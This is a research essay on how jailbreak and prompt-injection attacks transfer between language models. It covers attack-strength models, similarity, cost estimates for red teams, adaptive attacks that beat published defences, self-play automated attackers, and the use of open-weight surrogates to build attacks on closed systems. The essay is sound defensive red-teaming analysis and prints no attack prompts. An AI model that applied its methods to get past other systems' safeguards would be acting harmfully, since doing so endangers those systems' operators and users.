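The earlier example of common tricks and strong attacks had only two levels of strength. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, replaces them with a continuous scale. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treat language models as the people taking the exam, test prompts as the questions and safe responses as the correct answers. Rewritten to give the attacker's chance of success, their formula is

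$$P(\text{attack } j \text{ beats model } m)=\sigma\big(a_j(b_j-\theta_m)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $b_j$ is the strength of the attack and $\theta_m$ is the robustness of the model. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the probability of success rises with $b_j - \theta_m$. An attack succeeds half the time when its strength equals the model's robustness. When its strength is two units higher than the robustness, it succeeds 88% of the time with a discrimination of 1 and 98% with a discrimination of 2.

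When every attack has the same discrimination, screening always favours the robust source. Suppose an attacker tries one pool of attacks on a weak model A and a robust model B, and every discrimination is 1. Dividing an attack's chance of beating B by its chance of beating A gives

$$\frac{\sigma(b-\theta_B)}{\sigma(b-\theta_A)}=\frac{1+e^{\theta_A-b}}{1+e^{\theta_B-b}}$$

The ratio of an attack's chance of beating model B to its chance of beating model A rises with the attack's strength. If B is three units more robust than A, a very weak attack is about 20 times less likely to beat B than A, while a very strong one beats both nearly every time. The attacks that beat B are therefore stronger on average than those that beat A, so they do better against any third model, weak or robust.

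This no longer holds when discrimination varies. Suppose a pool contains 900 sharp attacks, which always beat weak models and never beat robust ones, and 100 blunt attacks, which beat any model half the time. Then 950 attacks beat the weak model A and 50 beat the robust model B. Let C be another weak model and D another robust one. The table shows how often the attacks that beat each source also beat C and D.

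| Source | Weak target C | Robust target D |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model A | 97% | 3% |
| Robust model B | 50% | 50% |

Attacks from the robust source now work much better against the robust target and much worse against the weak one. An intricate jailbreak could behave like a blunt attack if it sometimes gets past strong safety training but weaker models often fail to follow its instructions.

Real prompts vary in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and a statistical test rejected equal discrimination in all eight. In the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of discrimination was between 46% and 97% of the mean. Many of these prompts are plain requests and not attacks, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on which models are tested.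 Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a robust source helps against every target.

A mixture of sharp and blunt attacks might explain why gpt-oss-120B was a poor source of attacks against weak models, and why hardened image classifiers were poor sources against undefended ones at small budgets. But in both cases the researchers built attacks on each source separately instead of filtering a shared pool, so the formula makes no firm prediction about their results.

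### Whether safety fits one scale

If robustness lies on a single scale, the more robust of two models is less likely to fail under any given attack, whatever the attacks' discriminations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether a single scale fits safety behaviour. They ran 192 chat models on eight benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete results, they looked for a smaller set of underlying abilities that could reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One ability explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

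The three abilities are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and, with the opposite sign, one of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too. Truthfulness has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm has a moderate one (0.65).

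These percentages probably exaggerate how many scales matter for attacks. Truthfulness has little to do with resisting a jailbreak. Two of the harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, rank models similarly (correlation 0.89). The contextual-harm ability may partly reflect the scoring, since its two benchmarks are the only ones of the eight that use string matching to recognise a refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the existence of at least two abilities as firmly established. But their benchmarks don't test prompt injection, and Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model may refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to injections.

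Even a high correlation leaves many exceptions to a strict ladder. If two abilities with correlation $\rho$ follow a normal distribution across models, the chance that two randomly chosen models are in the opposite order on the two abilities is

$$\frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.89, this happens to 15% of pairs. At 0.65, it happens to 27%.

With several scales of robustness, "downward" is clear only for a particular kind of attack, because the order of two models can change, as it did for Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-Max under the ReNeLLM jailbreak. Screening also becomes narrower, because attacks that beat a model with strict refusals may have no advantage against a target that resists attacks in some other way.

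The prompt-injection competition gives weaker evidence that robustness has several scales rather than one. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and ranked them for each group of models. Fake reasoning steps worked well against all groups. Fake formatting marks were especially effective against the GPT and Claude models, while open-weight models were vulnerable to some strategies that did not rank near the top overall. A single scale could also produce this pattern if attacks differ in discrimination, because attacks whose success falls more slowly as robustness rises rank higher on robust models. General capability cannot replace a robustness scale, since its correlation with the models' attack success rates was only −0.31 and not statistically significant.

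A model's position on a scale also depends on how people use it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested seven models with prompts that gave them a role or personality.

In one setting, this 2026 study found that role prompts changed the attack success rate from a baseline of 14% to between 4% and 64%. The same personality had different effects on different models and attacks, so role prompts can change how models rank by attack success rate.

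### Similarity between source and target

Strength alone gives no reason for attacks to do especially well within a model family, as they did between the two gpt-oss models. Angell and colleagues measured both strength and similarity. Their 10,329 prompts combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests, and their 20 open-weight models had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfilled the harmful request. The strength of a prompt on a model is its average score over ten responses:

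$$\mu=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\text{score}_k$$

This strength depends on the source, whereas $b_j$ in item response theory is the same for every model. If one prompt averages 0.5 on a robust source and another averages 0.5 on a weak source, the first is probably the stronger attack.

To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the full sets of prompt-and-neighbour pairs for two models. Their mutual nearest-neighbour similarity is

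$$m=\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

If 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't just reflect a shared tendency to refuse.

Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. They counted a prompt as successful if the target's best response to it scored at least 0.5. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful prompt was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

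Strength was a good predictor for all pairs of highly similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so high similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, prediction improved more steadily with similarity. But there were only six such models, and three were 70B versions of Llama, so it is hard to separate the effect of similarity from that of model family.

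These results don't test the direction of transfer, because Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions. The similarity of two models is also the same whichever one is the source, so it can explain why one source works better than another against a given target, but it can't by itself explain why attacks transfer down more than up. Separate figures for the two directions in all 190 pairs would show whether an attack's strength on a robust model predicts success better than its strength on a weak one.

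Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), reports that jailbreaks which give the model a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language jailbreaks use representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of particular models.

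*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) helps explain how jailbreak prompts can transfer between models that have little in common internally. It considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. Any altered input that fools one, including a jailbreak prompt, must also fool the other, but an attack that changes the internal representations directly may work on only one. In experiments with language models, such attacks jailbroke the source model but failed to transfer.

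An attack can also fit its source model too closely. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) argues that dependence on the source model's distribution limits transfer, and reports a success rate of about 97% on GPT models for a method that reduces this dependence. If a long search against a hardened model increases this dependence, attacks found on hardened models should transfer worse, the opposite of what screening predicts. This might have happened with gpt-oss-120B, which took many more attempts to jailbreak than Qwen3-8B. But Cai and colleagues found no consistent change in transfer when they ran the GCG search for longer.

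### Increasing similarity by distillation

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have some other cause, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's responses. In three experiments, the student and teacher came from different families:

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
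| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B |

Each student trained on its teacher's responses to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safeguards, the researchers added 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests. They sent the teacher no harmful requests during this process.

Distillation raised the similarity of the Gemma and Qwen pair from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of neighbours the two models agreed on rose from about 44% to about 59%. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. After distillation, jailbreaks from the fixed set transferred better from student to teacher in all three pairs, at every strength threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Angell and colleagues also used GCG to build new attacks on the students before and after distillation, and those built afterwards transferred better.

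This is the best evidence that similarity itself improves transfer, but the added refusals may also have made the students more robust. In that case, fewer weak prompts would have passed the strength threshold, and transfer would have improved through screening alone. To rule this out, the researchers could train the same student on the same refusals but with harmless responses from a different teacher. If similarity is the cause, transfer to the original target should improve much less.

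### Chance differences between models trained the same way

Chance alone can explain some differences between sources. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. For each of 25 collections of training data, they took three models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. Every finished model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge recorded how often it failed to refuse.

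The researchers compared models in three ways. They correlated the models' failure rates on individual prompts, after correcting for sampling noise. They calculated a transfer ratio by taking the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and dividing the second model's failure rate on them by the first model's. To avoid counting lucky successes, they chose these prompts using half of the first model's responses and measured its failure rate on the other half. They also checked how many of the prompts that worked on one model at least nine times in ten did the same on another.

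| What the two models share | Correlation | Transfer ratio | Reliable prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data therefore reduced the attacks' success by about 7%, and changing the data as well reduced it by only about 1% more. The random seed mattered little. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, the correlation was 0.844, only slightly higher than for runs with different seeds. Tiny differences in how the processors carry out the calculations were enough to produce a model with different weaknesses.

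If each model's failure rates are the sum of independent effects, the correlations imply that roughly 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all the models, 3% comes from the data, 17% from the pretraining run and 2% from the order of the safety training. The large common share supports the idea that some attacks are generally stronger than others. But all the models had the same architecture, size and safety training, so models from different companies probably have less in common.

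About half of the differences in robustness among these models also came from chance in training. The pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in average failure rates and the order of the safety training for 19%. The data accounted for the other 49%.

The best attack often changed from one training run to the next. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the most successful one on a model remained the most successful in 67% of model pairs after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, a new pretraining run reversed their order 25.3% of the time.

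Such accidents have no preferred direction, so they could easily explain a modest difference between two sources but not a consistent pattern across 13 agents. A new pretraining run could, for example, make attacks from one hardened model transfer 7% better than attacks from one undefended model. The study covers only small models and counts any failure to refuse as a success, even if the response is useless. Its judge also missed many refusals, and a correction based on checked labels lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. But the difference between shared and separate runs remained in a sample of responses labelled by hand.

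### Weaknesses that all models share

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks from robust agents transfer well because they exploit basic flaws in how most models follow instructions. Xu and colleagues similarly think that jailbreaks transfer because models share "unaligned" regions in their internal representations.

There is some evidence that such flaws exist. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that presented the task as a simulation and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction in models' internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective, which suggests that many jailbreaks work through a common mechanism. Neither finding shows that attackers are more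 likely to discover these flaws on hardened models.

Most transfer results are equally consistent with screening. For example, *CCJA* (2025) reports that jailbreaks built on the safer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models lost at most 5% of their success on Mistral and Vicuna compared with direct attacks, while jailbreaks built on the less safe models typically lost about 20% when transferred to safer ones. The jailbreaks built on the Llama models may exploit more general flaws, or they may only be stronger.

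To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare attacks of equal strength. They could measure each attack's strength on a panel of models that excludes both its source and the target. If strength alone matters, equally strong attacks found on Opus and Qwen should work equally well on the target. If attacking hardened models uncovers more general flaws, the attack from Opus should still work better. The competition's replay already contains results for every attack on up to 15 models, so a first version of this test would need no new experiments. The strength estimates would be rough, because each attack was run only once per model.

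Researchers could also try altering the supposed flaw. If a change inside several models blocked attacks found on robust models, but did much less against equally strong attacks found on weak models, the two groups of attacks would have to work differently.

The closest existing test found no weaknesses shared between safeguards beyond the difficulty of the requests themselves. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attacked seven safeguards separately and measured whether pairs of them failed on the same harmful requests, using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. Two independent runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a phi of 0.620, because some requests are easier to attack than others. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include a separate guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five of these pairs exceeded the no-safeguard level,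 by at most 0.026.

This test is informative because it includes a comparison with an undefended model, which studies of transfer between hardened models rarely do. Its result may not apply to those models, since safeguards added to a model differ from safety training. For now, screening explains the same transfer results with fewer assumptions, and the claim about basic flaws remains untested.

### How the explanations fit the cases

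Some results for image classifiers need separate explanations, such as the smoothness of slightly hardened networks, the size of the attack budget, or gradients that a defence has hidden. The table compares the three general explanations and lists other likely causes.

| Result | Screening for strength | Similarity | Shared basic flaws | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found on Opus 4.5 did better than attacks found on weak agents | Fits | Can't explain it alone | Fits | Easier scenarios, attacks already tried on other models |
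| Prompts that beat GPT-4 did better on GPT-3.5 and Gemini than prompts that beat Vicuna | Fits | Might explain GPT-3.5, but not Gemini | Fits | Easier requests |
| gpt-oss-120B was the worst source against two weak models and the best against gpt-oss-20B | Fits only if discrimination varies | Fits | Doesn't fit | Attacks too dependent on their source |
| ReNeLLM beat Claude 3.7 but not Qwen2.5-Max | Doesn't fit a single scale | No prediction | No prediction | Filters around the model |
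| Slightly hardened classifiers were the best sources against undefended ones | Doesn't explain the peak | Fits in part | Fits in part, through shared robust features | Smoothness |
| At small budgets, strongly hardened classifiers were good sources only against hardened targets | Fits only if discrimination varies | Fits | Doesn't fit | Many attacks fail on a hardened source |
| Attacks built on undefended classifiers beat early defences | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Hidden gradients made the defences look robust |
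| Models trained in the same way failed on different jailbreaks | Explains most of the overlap | Plausible, but not measured | No prediction | Chance in pretraining |
| Pairs of safeguards failed together no more than two attacks on an undefended model | Fits | No prediction | Doesn't fit | Too few safeguards to detect a small effect |

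## Choosing which models to red-team

A red team with a limited number of attempts should usually use them on the model it wants to protect. Attacking a more robust model instead is better mainly when the team is building a benchmark that has to challenge robust models, or when attempts on the target are scarce or expensive. The figures from the prompt-injection competition show roughly how expensive those attempts must be to justify searching on a more robust model.

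### What an attack costs

Attackers in the competition needed about 200 attempts per success on Claude Opus 4.5 (a 0.5% success rate) and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, so the number of attempts needed per success stayed roughly constant throughout the competition. The $40,000 prize pool works out to about 15 cents per attempt, or $29 per success on Opus and $1.70 on Gemini, not counting the cost of running the models.

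Let $r$ be the success rate on the model the team practises on, and $t$ the share of those successful attacks that transfer to the target. A thousand attempts then give $1000\,r\,t$ working attacks on the target. The table applies this formula to three practice models. The Gemini figures rest on the assumption that its attacks transfer as well as those found on Qwen3 VL, another weak model. Where the practice model is also the target, the table includes only attacks that worked again when the researchers reran them.

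| Practice model | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Working on Opus 4.5 | Working on Sonnet 4.5 | Working on a more vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | at least 2.5 | at least 2.2 | 2.2–4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | at least 1.2 | at least 5 | 1.2–6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 0–0.3 | about 0.9 | 21–54 |

Red-teaming Gemini produces at least five times as many attacks that work on a vulnerable target as red-teaming Opus does. When the target is Sonnet, red-teaming Opus produces more than twice as many working attacks as red-teaming Gemini, but red-teaming Sonnet directly probably produces even more.

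Opus looks like the best model to red-team for attacks that work on every model. A thousand attempts on Opus would yield at most 2.2 such attacks, because at least one other model resisted 56% of the attacks found on it. The limit for Gemini is about 0.3 per thousand, since attacks found there would also have to work on Opus.

The earlier Gray Swan competition had less robust models and a higher yield. Zou reports one rule violation in every 25 chats, with 15% to 50% of attacks transferring. At those rates, a thousand chats with an average model would produce 6 to 20 attacks that also work on another model.

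These figures ignore the cost of trying the attacks on the target. If one try there costs as much as $k$ attempts on the practice model, the cost of each working attack is

$$\frac{1/r+k}{t}$$

Practising on Opus is then cheaper than practising on Gemini when

$$\frac{t_{\text{Opus}}}{t_{\text{Gemini}}}>\frac{200+k}{12+k}$$

If every attempt costs the same ($k=1$), Opus is worth using only if its attacks transfer about 15 times as often as Gemini's. They do when the target is Sonnet, where at least 44% of attacks from Opus transfer, compared with about 1% from Gemini. The advantage is much smaller against a weak target. If attacks from Opus transfer 1.5 times as often, Opus is worth using only when a try on the target costs more than about 360 attempts on the practice model. That could happen if the target's provider bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, but a developer testing its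 own model doesn't face bans.

The same formula shows when to practise on Opus instead of attacking Sonnet directly. Attacking Sonnet directly takes about 100 attempts per success. Going through Opus takes up to 455 attempts on Opus and two or three on Sonnet, so it saves money only if an attempt on Sonnet costs at least about five times as much as one on Opus. The threshold may be higher, because easy scenarios and attacks that participants had already tried elsewhere may have inflated the transfer rates from Opus.

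### Why old attacks say little about a new model

A team testing one hardened model can replay published attacks on it with very little effort. If one works, the team has found a flaw that anyone can exploit, but if they all fail, it has learned much less.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with known attacks or a generic automated search. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using programs that proposed attacks, scored the system's responses and used the best attempts to write new ones. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives some of the results.

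| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate classifier | – | 71% |
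| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These are worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. The rates therefore show that a determined attacker can get through, but not how much effort that takes. They also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

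Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can overstate a model's robustness for two reasons. Developers often use known attacks to design or train a defence, which can then block those attacks without resisting new ones. Known attacks also only had to work on the models available at the time, and an attack that beats a weak model may be far too weak to beat a robust one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts such tests as a baseline but warns that a real attacker who knows the defence will adapt to it.

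Running more of the same attacks doesn't show whether a model would withstand better ones. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Six thousand failures would put it below 0.05%, but only for attacks of the same quality. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts and says this is no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

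A limit on attack success estimated from one attacker's failures can be far too low for a better-trained attacker. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections. One version failed in all 1,800 of its attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, which puts that version's success rate below 0.17%. After two more rounds of training, the attacker succeeded in 29.2% of attempts on the same set of tasks.

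### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained by self-play. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In each round, it wrote an injection, tried it on a defender, revised it and submitted a final version. It received a reward if the injection worked, and the defender received one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, simple tricks stopped working, so GPT-Red had to find better ones.

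The announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, compared with 13% for human attackers.

The 13% figure for human attackers is hard to reconcile with the competition's own data, which include 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario. People must therefore have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%). OpenAI may have used a different set of scenarios, or the 13% may be the average success rate of single attacks, which is the measure compared in the research paper on *GPT-Red*. According to the paper, people may also find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

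GPT-Red writes new attacks for each target, so its success on many models doesn't show that attacks transfer downward. Its skill at finding attacks does carry over between targets. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. In a separate test, attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others.

The attacks themselves carried over less reliably. When an early version trained against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always beat the other eight. OpenAI also replayed fixed attacks on earlier GPT-5 models, but didn't compare them with attacks found on weaker models, so the replay doesn't settle the question either. To test downward transfer properly, OpenAI could take attacks that GPT-Red found on GPT-5.5 and on GPT-5.1, and replay both sets on a third model.

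OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The most robust version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which come from the user, or about one in 2,000. Because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, this rate is weaker evidence of how well it resists other attackers.

When OpenAI replayed human-written indirect injections from the competition on GPT-5.6, none worked, though the judge wrongly counted one as a success. New attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same kind of scenario succeeded just under 4% of the time. A team that relied on the replay alone would have concluded that the model was completely secure.

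Testing a model this robust can be very expensive. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Most outside teams can't afford that, so they need another way to make progress on a model that resists almost every attack they try.

### When the target is too hard to learn from

Red-teamers improve their attacks by comparing those that work with those that don't. If everything fails, they have nothing to compare. Automated attackers that learn by trial and error have the same problem. The attacker in Yin's experiment writes a group of $K$ injections for the same task and learns from the differences in their results. If each injection succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

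$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

The chance that a group of ten attacks includes both successes and failures is about 5% at the competition's success rate for Opus and 59% at its rate for Gemini. This chance is highest when half of the attacks work, and a target on which every attack works is as useless for learning as one on which none do.

Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on a series of increasingly robust OpenAI models. They tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 prompt-injection tests, and allowed ten attempts per test. GPT-5.6-Terra is more robust than GPT-5.6-Luna.

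| Models the attacker trained on, in order | Final target | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 45.0% |

Starting on an easier model helped only if the attacks learned there sometimes worked on the next one. The attacker that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed 1,800 times on Terra. After it had also trained on Luna, 1.9% of its attempts on Terra succeeded, which was a low rate but enough for it to learn from.

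The finished attacker also worked on six models it hadn't trained on. Its success rate within ten attempts ranged from 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash to 95.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash, while the untrained attacker never exceeded 0.2%. Yin and colleagues didn't test the earlier version, trained only up to Luna, on these models, so the results show that the attacker's skill transfers, but not whether training on a more robust model made it transfer better. Against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, the finished attacker succeeded on 7.3% of tests.

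An older version of the target can be a good model to practise on. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised its success rate against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without more training, the attacker succeeded on 73.9% of tests against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported was better at resisting injections.

A team can also get more feedback without changing the target. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a second language model predicts whether each new attack is more likely to succeed than the best one so far, so the attacker gets feedback even when every attempt fails. These predictions can be wrong, so the attacker may learn to produce attacks that the second model rates highly but that fail against the target.

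### Attackers that are weaker than the target

How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the attacker. For *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) paired language models as attackers and targets in more than 500 combinations. They first removed the attackers' safeguards so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker then used two jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. A later version, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, covers more than 600 pairs and reports the same main trends.

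Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Across targets, their median estimate of the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.5\,\delta-0.7)}}$$

An attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 33% of requests. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, and it would succeed on about 7% of requests against a target that scored 85%. A weak attacker would therefore probably fail most of the time, even against a target whose safeguards are no better than average. A team whose attacks keep failing may learn more from using a more capable attacking model than from making more attempts.

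Capability and robustness are different. Several early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the general estimate. They also warn that special training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker than you would expect from its test score. Yin's attacker, with only 4 billion parameters, learned to beat some of OpenAI's most robust models.

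Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. That hadn't happened in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. On a selection of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours people, since more than 500 took part and only one had to succeed, but the result is still a good reason to keep some of the budget for human testers.

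A team can save money by using a cheap judge to score attempts during the search, as long as it checks all the attempts properly afterwards. When Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded within 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge only helped to pick out the best attack.

### Building a benchmark

A benchmark for many models needs attacks of different strengths. Attacks found on weak models can separate weak models from robust ones, but they can't show which of two robust models is more secure. The 276 attacks found on Qwen3 VL gave Opus a failure rate of 0%, the same score a perfectly secure model would get.

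The competition's benchmark has this problem because successful attacks on weak models were much easier to find. It contains 344 attacks from Gemini and 44 from Opus. About 67 of its 2,679 attacks worked on Opus, its most robust model, and at least 40 of those came from the 194 attacks (7% of the benchmark) found on Opus and Sonnet. At the competition's success rate, raising the number of attacks from Opus to 100 would take about 11,000 more attempts. This is the clearest case in which red-teaming a hardened model is worth the extra attempts, because attacks found on weaker models can't replace the ones found on it.

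The benchmark should still include attacks from several weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL but none of the closed models, and a team that searched only on Opus would not have found them. Searching on several robust models also produces more varied attacks than searching on one. Early attackers that OpenAI trained against a single defender often converged on a narrow set of tricks.

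The team also has to decide how many attempts to make on each task. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, an automated method that revises a jailbreak in several steps. The first step produced 247 of its 477 successes on Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. Trying many tasks briefly is therefore a good way to collect attacks quickly, but most will be on easy tasks, which make transfer look better than it is. In OpenAI's test on ten data-theft tasks, an ordinary GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept making progress. After a first pass, the remaining attempts should go to tasks that are still unsolved.

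### Protecting weaker models

A company that runs several models can reuse the attacks it finds on the most robust one. At the competition's transfer rates, replaying one attack from Opus on the 12 other models would take 12 attempts and succeed on five to ten of them. If the team is already testing the robust model, these successes take little extra work. If it cares only about a weak model, it would do better to attack that model directly, since the 200 attempts needed for one success on Opus would produce about 17 on Gemini.

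Red-teamers also need direct attacks because real attackers will use them. A weak model may have flaws that a stronger model doesn't share, and an attacker has no reason to put more effort into a general attack when a simple one works.

Weak attacks can still help make a model robust. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test, and up to 89% in some. The training also included many other attacks, which may explain some of this resistance.

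### A procedure for choosing targets

For a team that mainly wants to test one model, the evidence supports the following steps:

1. Replay known attacks on the target several times each. Treat successes as flaws to fix, and don't treat failures as evidence of security.
2. Attack the target directly about 600 times, adapting to its responses. If the true success rate is 0.5%, this gives a 95% chance of at least one success.
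3. If some attempts succeed, stay with the target and build on them.
4. If none do, switch to the most robust model that the attacker can sometimes beat, preferably an earlier version of the target. Return as soon as the improved attacks occasionally work on the target.
5. Replay everything on the other models that matter, including attacks that failed where the team found them.

A practice model is too easy if nearly every attack on it succeeds, or if attacks keep improving against it but never work on the target. It is too hard if hundreds of attempts fail and the attacks aren't getting closer to working. If successful attacks rarely work again when repeated, or nearly all of them come from a few easy tasks, the team is probably overestimating how well its attacks will transfer.

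Sometimes the attack method is at fault. If attacks transferred from an undefended model work better than attacks developed directly on the target, the direct search is missing flaws, as it did with image classifiers that hid their gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a similar warning sign: an attack designed for a particular defence does no better than one that ignores it. In both cases, the team should improve the attack before it switches to another target or calls the model robust.

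## Estimating the risk from open-weight surrogates

An attacker can prepare a jailbreak in private on an open-weight surrogate and, as Angell and colleagues warn, immediately apply it to a closed system. The potential damage depends on how often the attacks transfer. Two well-known studies, one of text and one of images, found very different transfer rates.

### Text attacks from open chat models

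Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the GCG search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used it on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco to build suffixes, which are strings of characters added to the end of a request. They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 new harmful requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
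|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
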